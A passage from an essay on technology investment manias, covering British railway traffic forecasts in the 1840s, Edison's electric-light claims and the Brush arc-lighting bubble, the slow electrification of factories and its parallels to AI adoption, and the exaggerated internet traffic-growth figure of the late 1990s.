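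As the sums involved grew, the forecasts got less attention. In 1844 promoters still advertised their traffic estimates, but by late 1845 investors were judging a domestic line mainly by the names on its committee. The proposed Manchester and Southampton Railway listed 67 names in one prospectus. A month later it issued another with 101 names, headed by an earl, and no details of its traffic. In 1846 the House of Commons, overloaded with railway bills, stopped requiring committees to report on traffic and profits, and by 1847 promoters no longer hired traffic takers. One lawyer explained that investors' willingness to put up money had settled the question of demand.

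Odlyzko suspects that promoters were glad to be rid of the traffic takers because their forecasts were too low. The traffic takers predicted an average return of 7% for the lines Parliament approved in 1845, while many shareholders had 10% in mind. Odlyzko admits that his evidence is weak, but his suspicion fits the models of disclosure in the previous section, since a promoter gains by omitting a disappointing figure if investors don't infer anything from its absence.

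Even 7% was too optimistic, mainly because each traffic taker looked at one line at a time. Suppose 100 people a day travelled by coach between two towns, and three companies proposed different routes that could each carry them. Each company's traffic taker would double the 100 to 200, so the three forecasts would add up to 600 passengers, when the method allowed for only 200. Members of Parliament often asked traffic takers whether they had allowed for competing proposals, and they usually said no. The promoters of one line to Harrogate, in Yorkshire, expected £20,000 a year. The line cost four times its estimate to build, and it earned £10,557 because two other railways also served the town.

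### Adding up the forecasts

Odlyzko's main argument is a piece of arithmetic that investors could have done for the industry as a whole:

1. **Capital.** Working railways had raised £71 million by late 1845, unfinished ones already had permission to raise £51 million in shares, and Parliament's 1846 session added £95 million. That makes £217 million. Enthusiasts had far more in mind. George Hudson, the promoter known as the Railway King, thought the country could afford £70 million a year, which over five years would bring the total above £400 million.
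2. **Profit.** A 10% return on £200 million to £400 million is £20 million to £40 million a year.
3. **Revenue.** If running costs took a third of revenue, as optimists assumed, the railways needed revenue of £30 million to £60 million a year.

British railways took in £6.1 million in 1845, so their revenue had to grow five- to tenfold by about 1850. It had grown that fast in the previous decade, but from almost nothing. By 1845 it was already over 1% of national output, and the top of that range, about £60 million, would have been more than 10%.

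The second step is the weak point, because nobody at the time wrote down an expected total of £60 million. Odlyzko infers it from what investors said about individual lines, and many would have settled for a return of less than 10%. But even if they had been content with 5%, and running costs had taken a more realistic 40% of revenue, the railways would have needed revenue of £18 million a year on £217 million of capital, three times what they earned in 1845.

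Coach traffic provides a second check on the forecasts. Porter estimated from the tax records that coach passengers in England and Wales travelled about 358 million miles in 1834. Doubling that and charging two pence a mile gives £6 million a year, and freight at the usual proportion adds about £3 million. The traffic takers' method, applied once to the whole country, therefore gives about £9 million. Their separate forecasts for the lines approved in 1844 to 1846, added to the revenue of the older lines, came to at least £24 million.

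The industry's revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million, well above that supposed ceiling. The method assumed that the economy wouldn't grow, but it did, and freight in particular grew quickly. The calculation was a poor forecast, but it showed that the traffic takers had counted the same customers more than once.

By the end of 1850 investors had put £246 million into the railways, and revenue that year was £12.7 million. If running costs took 40% of revenue, investors were earning about 3% on their money. Revenue rose to £15 million in 1852 and £26.4 million in 1860, which was still below the lowest figure in the third step.

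Campbell's share price index of established railway companies rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to 1,718 in August 1845, then fell 58% to 727 by the end of 1850. Charlotte Brontë's shares in the York and North Midland Railway, which had originally cost £50, rose to £120 but were worth £20 by late 1849. A shareholders' committee found that the company's lines authorised before 1845 earned 7.65%, those authorised in 1845 earned 4.15%, and those authorised in 1846 earned 0.07%.

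### Why the accurate critics didn't persuade anyone

The second mania had powerful opponents, including *The Times*, *The Economist* and the merchant and politician James Morrison. They mostly warned that Britain couldn't afford to spend so much on construction so quickly, and put the limit at £20 million to £30 million a year. Enthusiasts replied that the country had raised over £100 million in a single year to fight Napoleon. Hardly anyone on either side asked the more important question of whether there would be enough customers. Morrison also complained that railway companies would make extortionate profits of 10%, and this must have encouraged people to buy the shares.

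The best analysis came from Lardner, who had popularised the fourfold figure. In October 1846 he wrote in the *Edinburgh Review* that Parliament had approved about 9,000 miles of railway. He calculated that for shareholders to earn even 5%, the public would have to spend £27 million a year on rail travel and freight, and the number of passengers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. He then dropped the subject, saying he lacked space. The passage was about 200 words of a 25,000-word article, and he never told readers that they were about to lose their money.

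Lardner was also easy to dismiss. He had argued in the 1830s that steamships could not cross the Atlantic, shortly before one did, and in 1840 he had run off with another man's wife. The *Edinburgh Review* printed his article anonymously, but several reviewers guessed that he wrote it. Odlyzko found only one British editor who may have understood the point of the passage, and at least two Americans who clearly did. Lardner's record was a fair reason to distrust his opinions, but any reader could have checked his multiplication. The warning came in time to be useful, since about half of the £246 million that investors had put in by 1850 was still unspent at the end of 1846.

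Other sceptics were right but gave no reasons. The economist John Ramsay McCulloch had been saying since 1832 that railways would be good for the country and bad for their shareholders. He was wrong for more than a decade, so when he predicted ruin again in 1846 without giving figures, investors had little reason to listen.

Investors did react to a warning from someone who would lose by giving it. In August 1846 George Carr Glyn, chairman of the newly merged London and North Western Railway, told shareholders that he personally doubted the company could keep up its 10% dividend. Within two days the shares fell 5%, from about 235 to 223. However, investors could have reached the same conclusion from published figures.

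### Was the mania irrational?

Campbell, a financial historian, disputes the idea that investors acted irrationally. He agrees that prices rose and then collapsed, but he finds no sign that shares in the established railways were priced above what their future income justified, which is how economists usually define a bubble.

He compared up to 41 railways with 20 large banks, insurers, canals, docks and utilities in each of 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, testing whether railway shares cost more than the others after allowing for dividends, dividend growth and risk. When he allowed only for current dividends and risk, railways were significantly more expensive in 31 to 110 weeks, depending on the method. When he also allowed for later dividend growth, the difference was not significant in any week.

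If a gas company's share costs £150 and pays a dividend of £6, it yields 4%. A railway share that pays the same dividend but costs £180 looks overpriced until its dividend rises to £7.20, which is 4% of £180. Railway dividends did rise, from an average of 4.3% of shareholders' paid-in capital at the start of 1843 to 7.2% in July 1847, almost two years after share prices peaked. They then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850. Campbell concludes that buyers in 1845 correctly expected dividends to rise, and that the later fall in share prices may reflect bad news they couldn't have foreseen.

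His test is informative about the shares he studied, but it covers only companies that were already operating, so it leaves out the new lines that absorbed so much of the money. It also credits investors with anticipating dividend growth that hadn't happened yet. Railway dividends rose and fell sharply while other firms' dividends barely changed, so the test may not reliably separate a premium for growth from a premium for being a railway. With about 40 companies in a typical week, it could also miss a real difference.

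The timing of the fall gives some support to each side. Railway shares lost 18.5% between August and November 1845, as promoters were flooding the market with rival lines, and began their long decline in January 1847, six months before dividends peaked. That looks like investors thinking ahead. But the index held steady in 1846, when Parliament approved a record mileage and the £217 million total became public. Investors who had done the arithmetic would probably have sold then. Some of the later bad news was also foreseeable. Campbell attributes the fall in dividends partly to the new mileage and the new shares issued to pay for it, and investors had known about both for years. The failed potato crop and the financial crisis of 1847 were harder to predict.

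The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Prices of the established railways may well have been reasonable given the dividends investors could expect over the next year or two, even though the building programme as a whole was a very bad investment. The established companies then bought, leased and built many of the new lines, so their shareholders paid for the programme too.

### Did the country gain anyway?

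Some people say that manias are good for society, because the investors' losses leave everyone else with something useful.

Harford argues that inventors expect rivals to copy them and compete away the profits, so they might not invest at all unless they were somewhat overoptimistic. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that US companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers. If AI follows the same pattern, it could be a disaster for investors and still benefit society.

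Traffic on British railways eventually caught up with the new lines. Revenue per mile fell from about £2,500 in 1845 to about £1,830 in 1848, as lines opened faster than traffic grew. By 1860 it was back above £2,500 on a network more than four times as long. The railways also cut the cost of moving coal, which used to double in price within a dozen miles of the mine.

But the fair comparison for the railways built during the manias is with those Britain would have built otherwise, which might have been better. The financial historian William Quinn told Harford that funding railways through a bubble left Britain with a badly designed network that causes problems to this day. To estimate the waste, the economist Mark Casson designed an alternative network for 1914 that would have given the same service with 13,000 miles of track instead of 20,000 and cost about 25% less to build.

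Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, accepts Casson's estimate of the waste but doubts that government planning would have prevented it. In the 1840s almost everyone, including the prime minister, Robert Peel, believed that railways would make their money by connecting big cities in straight lines. But most passengers made short local trips, and the "direct lines" lost money. In 1852 the engineer John Hawkshaw argued that the government would have built even more of them.

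Hudson paid dividends out of newly raised capital and had companies he controlled buy his own shares at inflated prices. The damage from the crash also went beyond shareholders' losses. Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, blames the collapse in railway spending for a nasty recession, but Quinn says the damage was limited because banks had mostly stayed out of railway shares. The bad harvest and the financial crisis of 1847 hit at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the slump was due to railways.

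The railways were almost certainly worth having, but the case for the mania is much weaker. Without it, Britain would probably have got many of the same lines some years later, with fewer duplicates and smaller losses for investors like the Brontës. But it would also have lacked some of the infrastructure that served the boom of the 1850s and 1860s. Odlyzko is torn about this, and told Harford it is debatable whether the public gained more from the railway bubble of the 1860s than investors lost.

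### What a forecaster could have known in 1845

A forecaster in London at the end of November 1845, with the newspapers and Porter's book to hand, could have been sure that railways worked, because they had carried passengers at a profit for 15 years. She could also have guessed that the network would grow enormously. Enthusiasts talked of 20,000 miles or more, which many people expected within a few years. Britain did eventually build that many, but it took until the early twentieth century.

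She had good evidence on whether current investors would be repaid. *The Times* had just published a list of railway projects, in which working lines and those already approved accounted for £122 million of capital. By the same arithmetic, a 10% return on that sum required about £18 million of revenue a year, three times what the railways then earned and twice what the traffic takers' method could justify for the whole country. The list also included 1,263 new projects that needed another £563 million. She might have expected Parliament to reject most of them, but every £100 million it approved would require a further £15 million of revenue a year.

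The first mania does much better on the same test. By 1837 the railways built, approved or under construction were expected to cost about £55 million in total, so they needed roughly £8 million in revenue to return 10%. That is just below the £9 million ceiling, although those lines could never have captured all the coach traffic in the country. An investor in 1837 would have had reason to doubt the promised returns, but could not have ruled them out with this test.

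She would have found it much harder to say when prices would fall. Railway shares had already dropped 18.5% from their August peak, but they then held steady for a year, so anyone who had expected an immediate collapse would have looked wrong until 1847.

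## Announcements ahead of the work, and slow adoption: electricity

In September 1878 Thomas Edison announced that he had solved the central problem of electric lighting. He gave the public much less evidence than British railway promoters, who had to defend their traffic figures, because he kept his method secret until he could patent it. He then spent 13 months trying to make a lamp that lasted, and succeeded after several prominent experts had called the idea hopeless. But electric power took another forty years to reach half of American factory machinery, so someone who believed Edison in 1878 and expected quick results would also have been wrong.

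### "I have it now!"

In 1878 the only practical electric light was the arc lamp, which makes a blinding spark between two sticks of carbon. The arc lamps Edison had seen were each as bright as 4,000 candles, while a gas jet equaled ten or twenty. Arc lamps suited lighthouses and foundries but were too bright for a parlor. Engineers wanted one generator to feed many small lamps, which they called the "subdivision" of the electric light. They knew that a thin piece of material glows when a current heats it, but every material they had tried over several decades had melted or burned up.

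Edison was 31 and already famous for the phonograph. On September 8 he visited the workshop of William Wallace, a Connecticut maker of generators and arc lamps. Six days later he told a reporter "I have it now!", according to the New York Sun's *Edison's Newest Marvel*, published on September 16. He claimed he could run ten thousand lights from one machine and light all of lower New York with fifteen or twenty of Wallace's generators. He promised to show the light to the public "in a few weeks". According to the article, 12 to 15 cents' worth of electricity would replace gas costing $2.50 to $3.

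Edison had only a spiral of platinum wire and a device that cut off the current when the wire got close to melting. According to Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light*, which draws on his laboratory records, every version that autumn flickered intolerably, gave too little light, or melted or broke. Edison seems to have been sincere. He had built similar regulators for telegraphs and assumed that he would soon find the right one.

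Anyone who checked the figures in the article had reason to doubt them. Edison said that power from his system would be 46 times cheaper than usual if it came from steam, and probably 95% cheaper if it came from water. But 46 times cheaper is about 98% cheaper, so power from a river would have cost more than power from burning coal. The reporter may have garbled the figures, but either way they were not a sound basis for selling gas shares.

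Many people sold their gas shares anyway. On October 8 *The Times* of London printed a letter quoting Edison, along with the *Sun*'s description. *The Spectator*, a London weekly, reported on October 12 that many gas shares had fallen by 5 to 10%.

The Spectator handled the news unusually well in a leading article in the same issue. It separated Edison's written claim that he could subdivide the light from his claim about price, which it had seen only in an interview. It was inclined to believe the first because he had already invented the phonograph. It doubted the second because generating electricity must use something up and underground wires would need expensive insulation. It also thought that gas companies had the money to take over much of the new business. On its news page, it expected the change to take at least two years.

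### What the backers' money showed

Edison was raising money throughout this period. In a letter of October 3, *To Grosvenor Lowrey*, he told his lawyer that all he wanted was "funds to push the light rapidly". Two days later Lowrey telegraphed that the investors would rather wait a week, until the light was fit to be seen. Lowrey advanced Edison $300 in the meantime.

The Edison Electric Light Company was formed on October 16, with backers that included a partner in Drexel, Morgan, the leading American investment bank. According to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, an archive project at Rutgers University, the company gave Edison $130,000 for research over the next two and a half years. The article in the Sun had appeared a month before the deal, when it could most help him attract investors.

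The bankers' investment was weaker evidence of their confidence in Edison than a forecaster might have thought. One founder represented William H. Vanderbilt, who had invested heavily in gas companies. Suppose a man owns $5 million of gas shares and sees a 10% chance that electric light will halve their value. His expected loss is $250,000, so he might sensibly buy a small stake in Edison's company even if he thinks it will probably fail. The bankers had hedged too. A letter from Lowrey to Edison on December 2 shows that Drexel, Morgan also owned the US patents for two rival systems.

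Even Lowrey was careful in private. In a letter of October 23, a week after the company was formed, he discussed how to represent the light "if it is or is to be what we suppose".

### What the doubters got right

The best-known doubter was William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, which sold neither gas nor lamps. In February 1879 he told a London audience that subdivision was "an absolute *ignis fatuus*", a will-o'-the-wisp. *Forty Years of Edison Service* (Martin, 1922) collects this and other dismissals, but its publisher was the New York Edison Company, which had a reason to choose the ones that had proved most wrong. Martin also quotes a much milder doubt from the physicist John Tyndall, who said that, knowing the practical difficulties, he would "prefer seeing it in Edison's hands to having it in mine".

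The doubters had a real physical argument. To switch lamps on and off separately, an engineer connects each one directly across the two main wires, like the rungs of a ladder. Suppose the generator produces a voltage *E* and has an internal resistance *ρ*, and there are *n* lamps of resistance *r*. If the wires themselves have no resistance, then:

power in each lamp = *E*²*r* / (*nρ* + *r*)²

With a 100-volt generator whose internal resistance is 1 ohm, the results are:

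| Resistance of each lamp | Power in one lamp on its own | Power in each of ten lamps | Total power generated for ten lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ohm | 2,500 watts | 83 watts | 9,090 watts |
| 100 ohms | 98 watts | 83 watts | 909 watts |

With low-resistance lamps, the kind everyone had, adding nine more lamps cuts the power in each by 97%, and the generator itself wastes most of the energy. With high-resistance lamps, the cut is only about 16%. Low-resistance lamps also draw ten times as much current for the same 83 watts, so they need a hundred times as much copper to lose no more power in the wires.

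So the doubters were right about the lamps they knew. A reader who could follow the algebra would have seen that their conclusion depended on *r*, and could have asked whether anyone might make a lamp with high resistance. Edison's team only worked out the need for high resistance around the end of 1878, about three months after he had announced success. It also made their job harder, because a high-resistance platinum lamp needs a long, thin wire, and these kept breaking.

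Gas companies had reasons to dismiss electric light. According to Martin, a witness told a House of Commons committee in 1879 that the street lighting threatened by arc lamps was only 10% of his company's output. Its sales grew by about 8% a year, so it would soon make up the loss. That was a fair argument about arc lamps, but Edison aimed to compete for the other 90%.

When asked on May 16, another witness said that Edison had never put forward any "practical statement" that would make a scientist pay much attention. This was harsh but close to the truth. The House of Commons' *Report from the Select Committee on Lighting by Electricity*, printed that June, ignored his lamp.

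### The lamp arrives

By the summer of 1879 Edison's investors were uneasy. When they insisted on seeing what they had paid for, his staff made some low-resistance lamps that lasted a few hours at best. Only pumping more air out of the bulb reliably helped, so the laboratory kept building better pumps.

In October Edison went back to carbon. Others had abandoned it because it burned, but it survived in his new vacuum. On October 22 his assistant Charles Batchelor recorded tests of a short piece of carbonised cotton thread. It had a resistance of about 100 ohms and glowed nearly as brightly as a gas lamp. Invention & Technology reports that the laboratory records contain no trace of the lamp that, in the popular story, burned for forty hours from October 21. In mid-November another assistant, Francis Upton, wrote home that they finally had a lamp that did what they wanted.

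This time Edison let outsiders see his work. After a private demonstration on December 3, the *New York Herald* published a full account on December 21, and he opened the laboratory to the public on New Year's Eve. *The Spectator* reported on January 3, 1880 that gas shares had fallen nearly 10% that week. The *Times* correspondent had seen sixty lamps burn for seven hours. He also reported that two of them had been burning for ten days and that the light cost a fortieth of the price of gas, but he largely had to trust Edison on both claims.

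In a letter to the New York Sun on January 4, rival inventor William Sawyer denied that Edison had run a lamp for 240 hours (ten days) and challenged him to a side-by-side test. Sawyer was selling a competing system, so his denial was weak evidence, but the test would have been informative whoever won.

### What a forecaster should have believed

The table gives rough estimates that seem defensible without hindsight.

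| Date | What the public had seen | Chance of a durable indoor lamp by the end of 1880 | Chance that electric light would be cheaper than gas by 1885 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1878 | An announcement, with the method kept secret | 30% | 5% |
| June 1879 | No lamp, nine months after Edison promised one in weeks | 20% | 3% |
| January 1880 | Sixty lamps burning in front of outsiders | 95% | 10% |

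After decades of failure, it was reasonable to start with a low estimate of the chance that Edison was close, then raise it, perhaps to 25%, because of his record with the telephone and phonograph. His announcement adds little evidence, since he was confident by temperament and needed money, and would probably have made it whether or not he was close.

By June 1879 Edison had missed his own deadline, which should have lowered the estimate. Preece's authority should have lowered it a little more, but not to zero, since he was assuming a kind of lamp that Edison was trying to replace. The demonstration then settled the capability claim within a few weeks but gave little evidence about price, so the last column hardly changes.

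Gas shareholders who sold on the news did badly. Shiman (1993), in *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s*, reports that gas shares soon recovered from the 1878 plunge and that American gas companies stayed very profitable throughout the next decade. Some sold more gas, because people used to bright streets wanted brighter rooms. Edison opened his first permanent power station in lower Manhattan in September 1882, four years after he promised to show his light within weeks. It served only a small part of the area he had talked about.

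### The British boom of 1882

Investors in London put their money into the older technology, arc lighting. The Anglo-American Brush company had bought the rights outside North America to a system designed by the American Charles Brush. After successfully lighting streets and factories, it began selling new companies the right to use the system in particular districts. Those companies raised money from the public and paid much of it to the parent. The parent's profits and share price rose, which made the next district company easier to sell.

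A London correspondent described the result in the New Zealand Herald's *Electric Lighting*, which another New Zealand paper printed in July 1882. Brush shares on which buyers had so far paid £4 were selling for £39, and investors were applying for three times as many shares in the new companies as were on offer. He saw that the parent company would keep its money whatever happened to the companies that bought the rights. He thought the real dangers were patent disputes and newer inventions overtaking the current ones. He considered the cost and efficiency of electric light "absolutely demonstrated", but cities that ran trials that year found otherwise.

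Thirty-nine British electrical ventures raised a total of £2.2 million in cash from the public in 1882. Edison's companies raised about £370,000 in the United States before 1886.

In August the Brush directors paid out the money from the district companies as a special dividend, with a bonus for themselves. In December they told shareholders to pay in more money to cover bank loans the directors had not disclosed. The founders were exempt, because they had issued themselves shares that counted as fully paid. By early 1884 an ordinary share sold for £1. Someone who had bought at £39 and made the further payments had paid £43 in total, and the special dividend had returned only a small part of it. By the end of 1885 all but one of the district companies had gone into liquidation, and their shareholders had got back less than 10% of their money.

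*The Economist* judged the mania well in December 1882. It expected the investments to pay off eventually, but not for the over-eager people who had made them that year, according to *Shorting the Future* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2020).

Historians still argue about how much the crash delayed electricity in Britain. In 1890 the United States had 235,000 arc lights in use, while Britain had about 700 on its streets. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is enormous, and both countries mostly used the same Brush system. The traditional explanations for Britain's lag are a restrictive 1882 law and cheap gas. Kennedy and Delargy find that neither had a perceptible effect on how the industry's shares performed at its launch, and they blame the Brush managers for squandering the industry's money.

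Shiman's figures suggest that adoption also depended on customers. He estimates that replacing five gas lamps with one arc lamp cost an American city about a third more but gave it about ten times as much light. Most American cities paid the extra, while British cities ran trials in 1882 and often went back to gas as soon as they saw the cost. American gas companies charged far more than their costs, so electricity looked less expensive by comparison. One trade journal said that electric light should be sold as "a desirable luxury", whereas Edison had promised light at a twentieth of the price of gas.

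### Why factories took forty years

Lighting was only the first use of electricity. Economists usually date its big effect on productivity to the 1920s, when electric motors had taken over American factories.

The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists were puzzled that computers were everywhere but productivity growth was slow. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about the dynamo, or electric generator. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares reached 50% about twenty years later.

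*From Shafts to Wires* (Warren Devine, 1983) had explained the reasons. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long metal shafts that ran along the ceilings, and leather belts connected each machine to a shaft. Managers put the machines that needed the most power closest to the engine and spread the factory over several floors to keep the shafts short. All the shafts had to turn even if only one machine was in use.

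The first factories to adopt electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but power was a small part of a factory's costs. If power is 2% of total costs, halving the power bill cuts total costs by 1%.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, spread them over a single floor in a cheaper building, move materials with overhead cranes where the belts had been, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. To get these gains, a company usually had to build a new factory, and few owners would scrap an old one that still made money. Companies also needed cheap electricity from a utility and engineers who knew how to design the new layout.

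Productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s. David calculated that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of this acceleration. That is a correlation across industries, and mass production methods spread at the same time, so the true contribution of electric motors is uncertain.

There was also an investment mania in the utilities supplying this power. In the 1920s, promoters such as Samuel Insull bought control of local power companies through chains of holding companies, each of which borrowed money to buy shares in the one below.

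Suppose a power company has $60 million of debt and $40 million of shares, and earns $7 million a year before interest. After paying 5% interest on its debt, it has $4 million left for shareholders. A holding company buys half the shares for $20 million, borrowing $12 million of that at 5%. It receives $2 million a year, pays $600,000 in interest, and keeps $1.4 million. If the power company's earnings fall by 20%, the holding company's profit falls by half. If a second holding company had borrowed to buy shares in the first, its profit would fall by more than half.

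A fall of that kind came in the Depression. Insull's main holding company went into receivership in 1932, and the Dow Jones index of utility shares lost almost 90% of its value in under three years. Yet Americans used more electricity in 1935 than in 1929.

### Does the delay carry over to AI?

*A history-lover's guide to the market panic over AI* (The Economist, 2025) reports that Odlyzko, the historian of the railway manias, sees closer parallels to AI in the American telegraph and electricity booms than in the railways. He reasons that railway and telecoms companies knew from early on how they would make money but misjudged how much, whereas nobody yet knew the main uses of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) or how companies would profit from it. Telegraphs at first mostly helped trains run smoothly, and telegraph companies fought price wars for years before commercial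 use took off after the Civil War.

The column suggests Nvidia might turn out like Brush, which took an early lead in a version of the technology that later lost out. It says arc lighting was too expensive to make business sense. That fits the London companies better than the United States, where arc lighting spread quickly in the 1880s before other lamps replaced it. Odlyzko's point about revenue has also weakened since March 2025, if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic is already profitable.

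The case for a slow AI transition rests on a comparison with the factories Devine studied. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor and kept the belts. An insurer might use AI to draft letters in seconds, but a customer still waits three weeks if four people have to sign off each claim. To shorten the wait, the insurer has to decide who is responsible for mistakes, rebuild its records so that software can use them, and persuade its regulator to accept the changes.

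Adopting AI is much easier than adopting electricity was, however. Electricity needed new lines to reach its users, while people can use AI on the phones and computers they already own. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed American adults under 65 in August 2025 and found that about 55% had used generative AI, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. They estimate that personal computers had reached about 20% three years after the first IBM PC. AI prices have also fallen much faster than electricity prices ever did. Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2025 that the cost of matching the original ChatGPT model on a standard test had dropped about 280-fold in two years.

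The number of users is a poor measure of how much they use generative AI. In the same survey, workers spent only 5.7% of their hours using it and reported time savings equal to 1.6% of all working hours. US Census Bureau surveys in mid-2025 found that only about 9% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services.

In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked payroll records to surveys of 25,000 workers in jobs exposed to AI. Two years after chatbots arrived, they found no significant effect on pay or hours and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. The systems those workers used were weaker than those of late 2026, so the study is better evidence about the pace of the first few years than about later effects.

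More recent payroll data show no clear effect either. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compared American industries by how much of their work language models could do. Through the first quarter of 2026, the more exposed industries were neither creating nor destroying jobs at a noticeably different rate from less exposed ones. Esposito and Zhang work at micro1, an AI company, but they acknowledge that this result is consistent both with their model and with AI having no effect at all.

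In their model, a given improvement in AI would cut paid working hours by 4.6% if it reached every business at once. If it spread over seven years, hours would dip by about a quarter of one percent and then recover.

The strongest argument that AI will spread faster than electricity did is that it may be able to do the reorganising itself. Unlike a motor, an AI system can help redesign the work, for example by writing the software that connects an insurer's old records, drafting the new procedure and testing it. If AI also speeds up AI research, as Amodei and OpenAI say it already does, these tools will keep improving while companies adopt them. But that claim is about progress inside laboratories. Factories in 1900 were not held back by a lack of better motors, and a better model will not by itself win a regulator's approval or get a manager to give up a department.

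The forty-year delay is a poor forecast for AI, but its causes are worth looking for in each industry. Software companies can change how they work within months and have little old equipment to replace. Hospitals and builders will probably take much longer. A forecaster who expects the whole economy to change by a given year should be able to say who will redesign the work and why the owners of the old arrangements will let them.

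New companies are one way around those owners because they start without the old layout. Esposito and Zhang find that companies founded in 1978 or later, when personal computers were just arriving, employed 42% of American workers on company payrolls by 1998. They also cite recent studies in which business formation rose 10 to 20% in industries where AI can help with the work of starting a company. Those studies count applications and registrations, and many registered businesses never hire anyone.

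## A growth figure that outlived its truth: internet and telecoms

The most famous claim of the internet boom was that traffic, the amount of data crossing the network, was doubling every 100 days. Checking a growth rate was much harder than seeing that Edison's lamps were lit, as visitors to his laboratory could on New Year's Eve 1879. The claim had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996, but by the time most people heard it, traffic was doubling about once a year, and companies were laying cable as if the old figure still held.

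### How the figure spread

Until 1995 the US National Science Foundation paid for the internet's main long-distance network, or backbone, and published measurements of its traffic, which was doubling about once a year. Then web browsers brought in the general public, and commercial carriers took over the backbone. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), two researchers at AT&T, estimated in *Growth of the Internet* that traffic rose from 16.3 terabytes (trillion bytes) a month in December 1994 to about 1,500 in December 1996, a 92-fold increase, or one doubling every 112 days.

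The largest backbone company, UUNET, belonged to the carrier WorldCom, which bought other companies largely with its own shares and so gained from a high share price. In 1997 the software company Inktomi published a paper attributing the 100-day figure to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce used the figure twice in *The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry and colleagues), crediting it to UUNET on one page but stating it as fact, with an endnote, in the introduction. The Associated Press then told newspaper readers that "the government said" traffic was doubling every 100 days.

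Douglas Galbi, an economist at the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), observed in *Growth in the "New Economy"* (2000) that such claims about traffic growth became broader and more authoritative the further they travelled from their source. That year Reed Hundt, a former FCC chairman, wrote in a book that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999, and gave no source. According to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, James Crowe, the head of the carrier Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and offered this as proof that the supply of fiber could not meet demand within the next few years.

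It is still unclear what UUNET was counting. In a mailing-list discussion, the network engineer Jessica Yu (2010) recalled that the figure described UUNET's own traffic over a short period, and she thought it unfair to assume that anyone had misled the public on purpose. In the same discussion, Odlyzko pointed out that the company's claims from 1998 to 2000 mostly seemed to concern capacity, meaning how much data its lines could carry. Galbi cites an account from inside UUNET that the company multiplied capacity by distance. By that measure, extending a 100-mile network to 1,000 miles with lines of the same speed counted as tenfold growth, even if customers sent no more data.

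Yu's defence fits 1997 better than 2000. In June 2000 UUNET's chairman, John Sidgmore, said that its US traffic had grown by 750% a year since 1995, which would be a 44,000-fold increase. At the end of 2000 O'Dell wrote in an email that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold.

### Eighteen doublings or five

Traffic that doubles every 100 days doubles about 18 times in five years and grows about 262,000-fold, compared with 32-fold if it doubles every year. No carrier tried to build a network 262,000 times bigger, so even people who believed the figure can't have applied it literally.

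The table compares Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates of US backbone traffic with what traffic would have been if it had kept doubling every 100 days after 1996.

| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

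The United States had about 150 million internet users at the end of 2000. For traffic to reach 37 million terabytes a month, each would have had to receive about 750,000 bits per second, day and night. Most had modems with a top speed of 28,000, and typically used them for less than an hour a day. Odlyzko published a similar calculation in 2001, but anyone could have done it earlier.

Coffman and Odlyzko had questioned the Commerce Department's figure within months. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) starts with 20 million home accounts, each online for about 25 hours a month and downloading about 5,000 bits per second. That comes to roughly 1,000 terabytes a month. Offices had more computers than homes, so the total had to be at least 2,000 terabytes.

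Coffman and Odlyzko then looked at published traffic figures from the public exchange points, where carriers hand data to one another. About 1,200 terabytes a month passed through these exchanges at the end of 1997. The two researchers guessed that half of all traffic never left one carrier's network and that 40% of the rest crossed private links, which left 30% for the public exchanges. Dividing 1,200 by 0.3 gives a total of about 4,000 terabytes a month.

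The 30% was a guess, but an error in it would affect the estimated growth rate much less than the estimated total. Traffic at the exchanges was doubling each year. For all traffic to have doubled every 100 days, or grown about 12.5-fold a year, the exchanges' share would have had to fall from 30% to about 5% in a single year. Other records also pointed to slower growth. Traffic at Telstra, Australia's main carrier, almost exactly doubled each year from 1997 to 2000, and traffic on the Swiss academic network's link to the United States grew by 88% a year. Traffic grew faster in some places, such as the London exchange, where Coffman and Odlyzko found growth of about 300% a year from early 1999 to early 2001.

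Outsiders could have tested Sidgmore's claims using figures he gave himself. Early in 1998 he told an interviewer that each year WorldCom's internet revenue was doubling and the capacity of UUNET's links was growing tenfold. If customers were buying all that capacity, the price per unit should have fallen by about 80% a year, but UUNET's prices had hardly fallen.

### Why people who knew better kept quiet

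After 1995, carriers kept their traffic data private. Slides from CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, cite this as the reason accurate growth figures took five years to surface.

In 2010 Odlyzko asked network engineers what they had believed at the time. According to his summary of their replies, people who had joined the industry in the late 1990s, especially at small companies, tended to take the claim seriously because their own traffic sometimes grew that fast. One remembered a thousandfold increase in two years. Veterans at large networks were sure it was false. They could see how much data UUNET exchanged with them, and suppliers told them how much equipment it was receiving.

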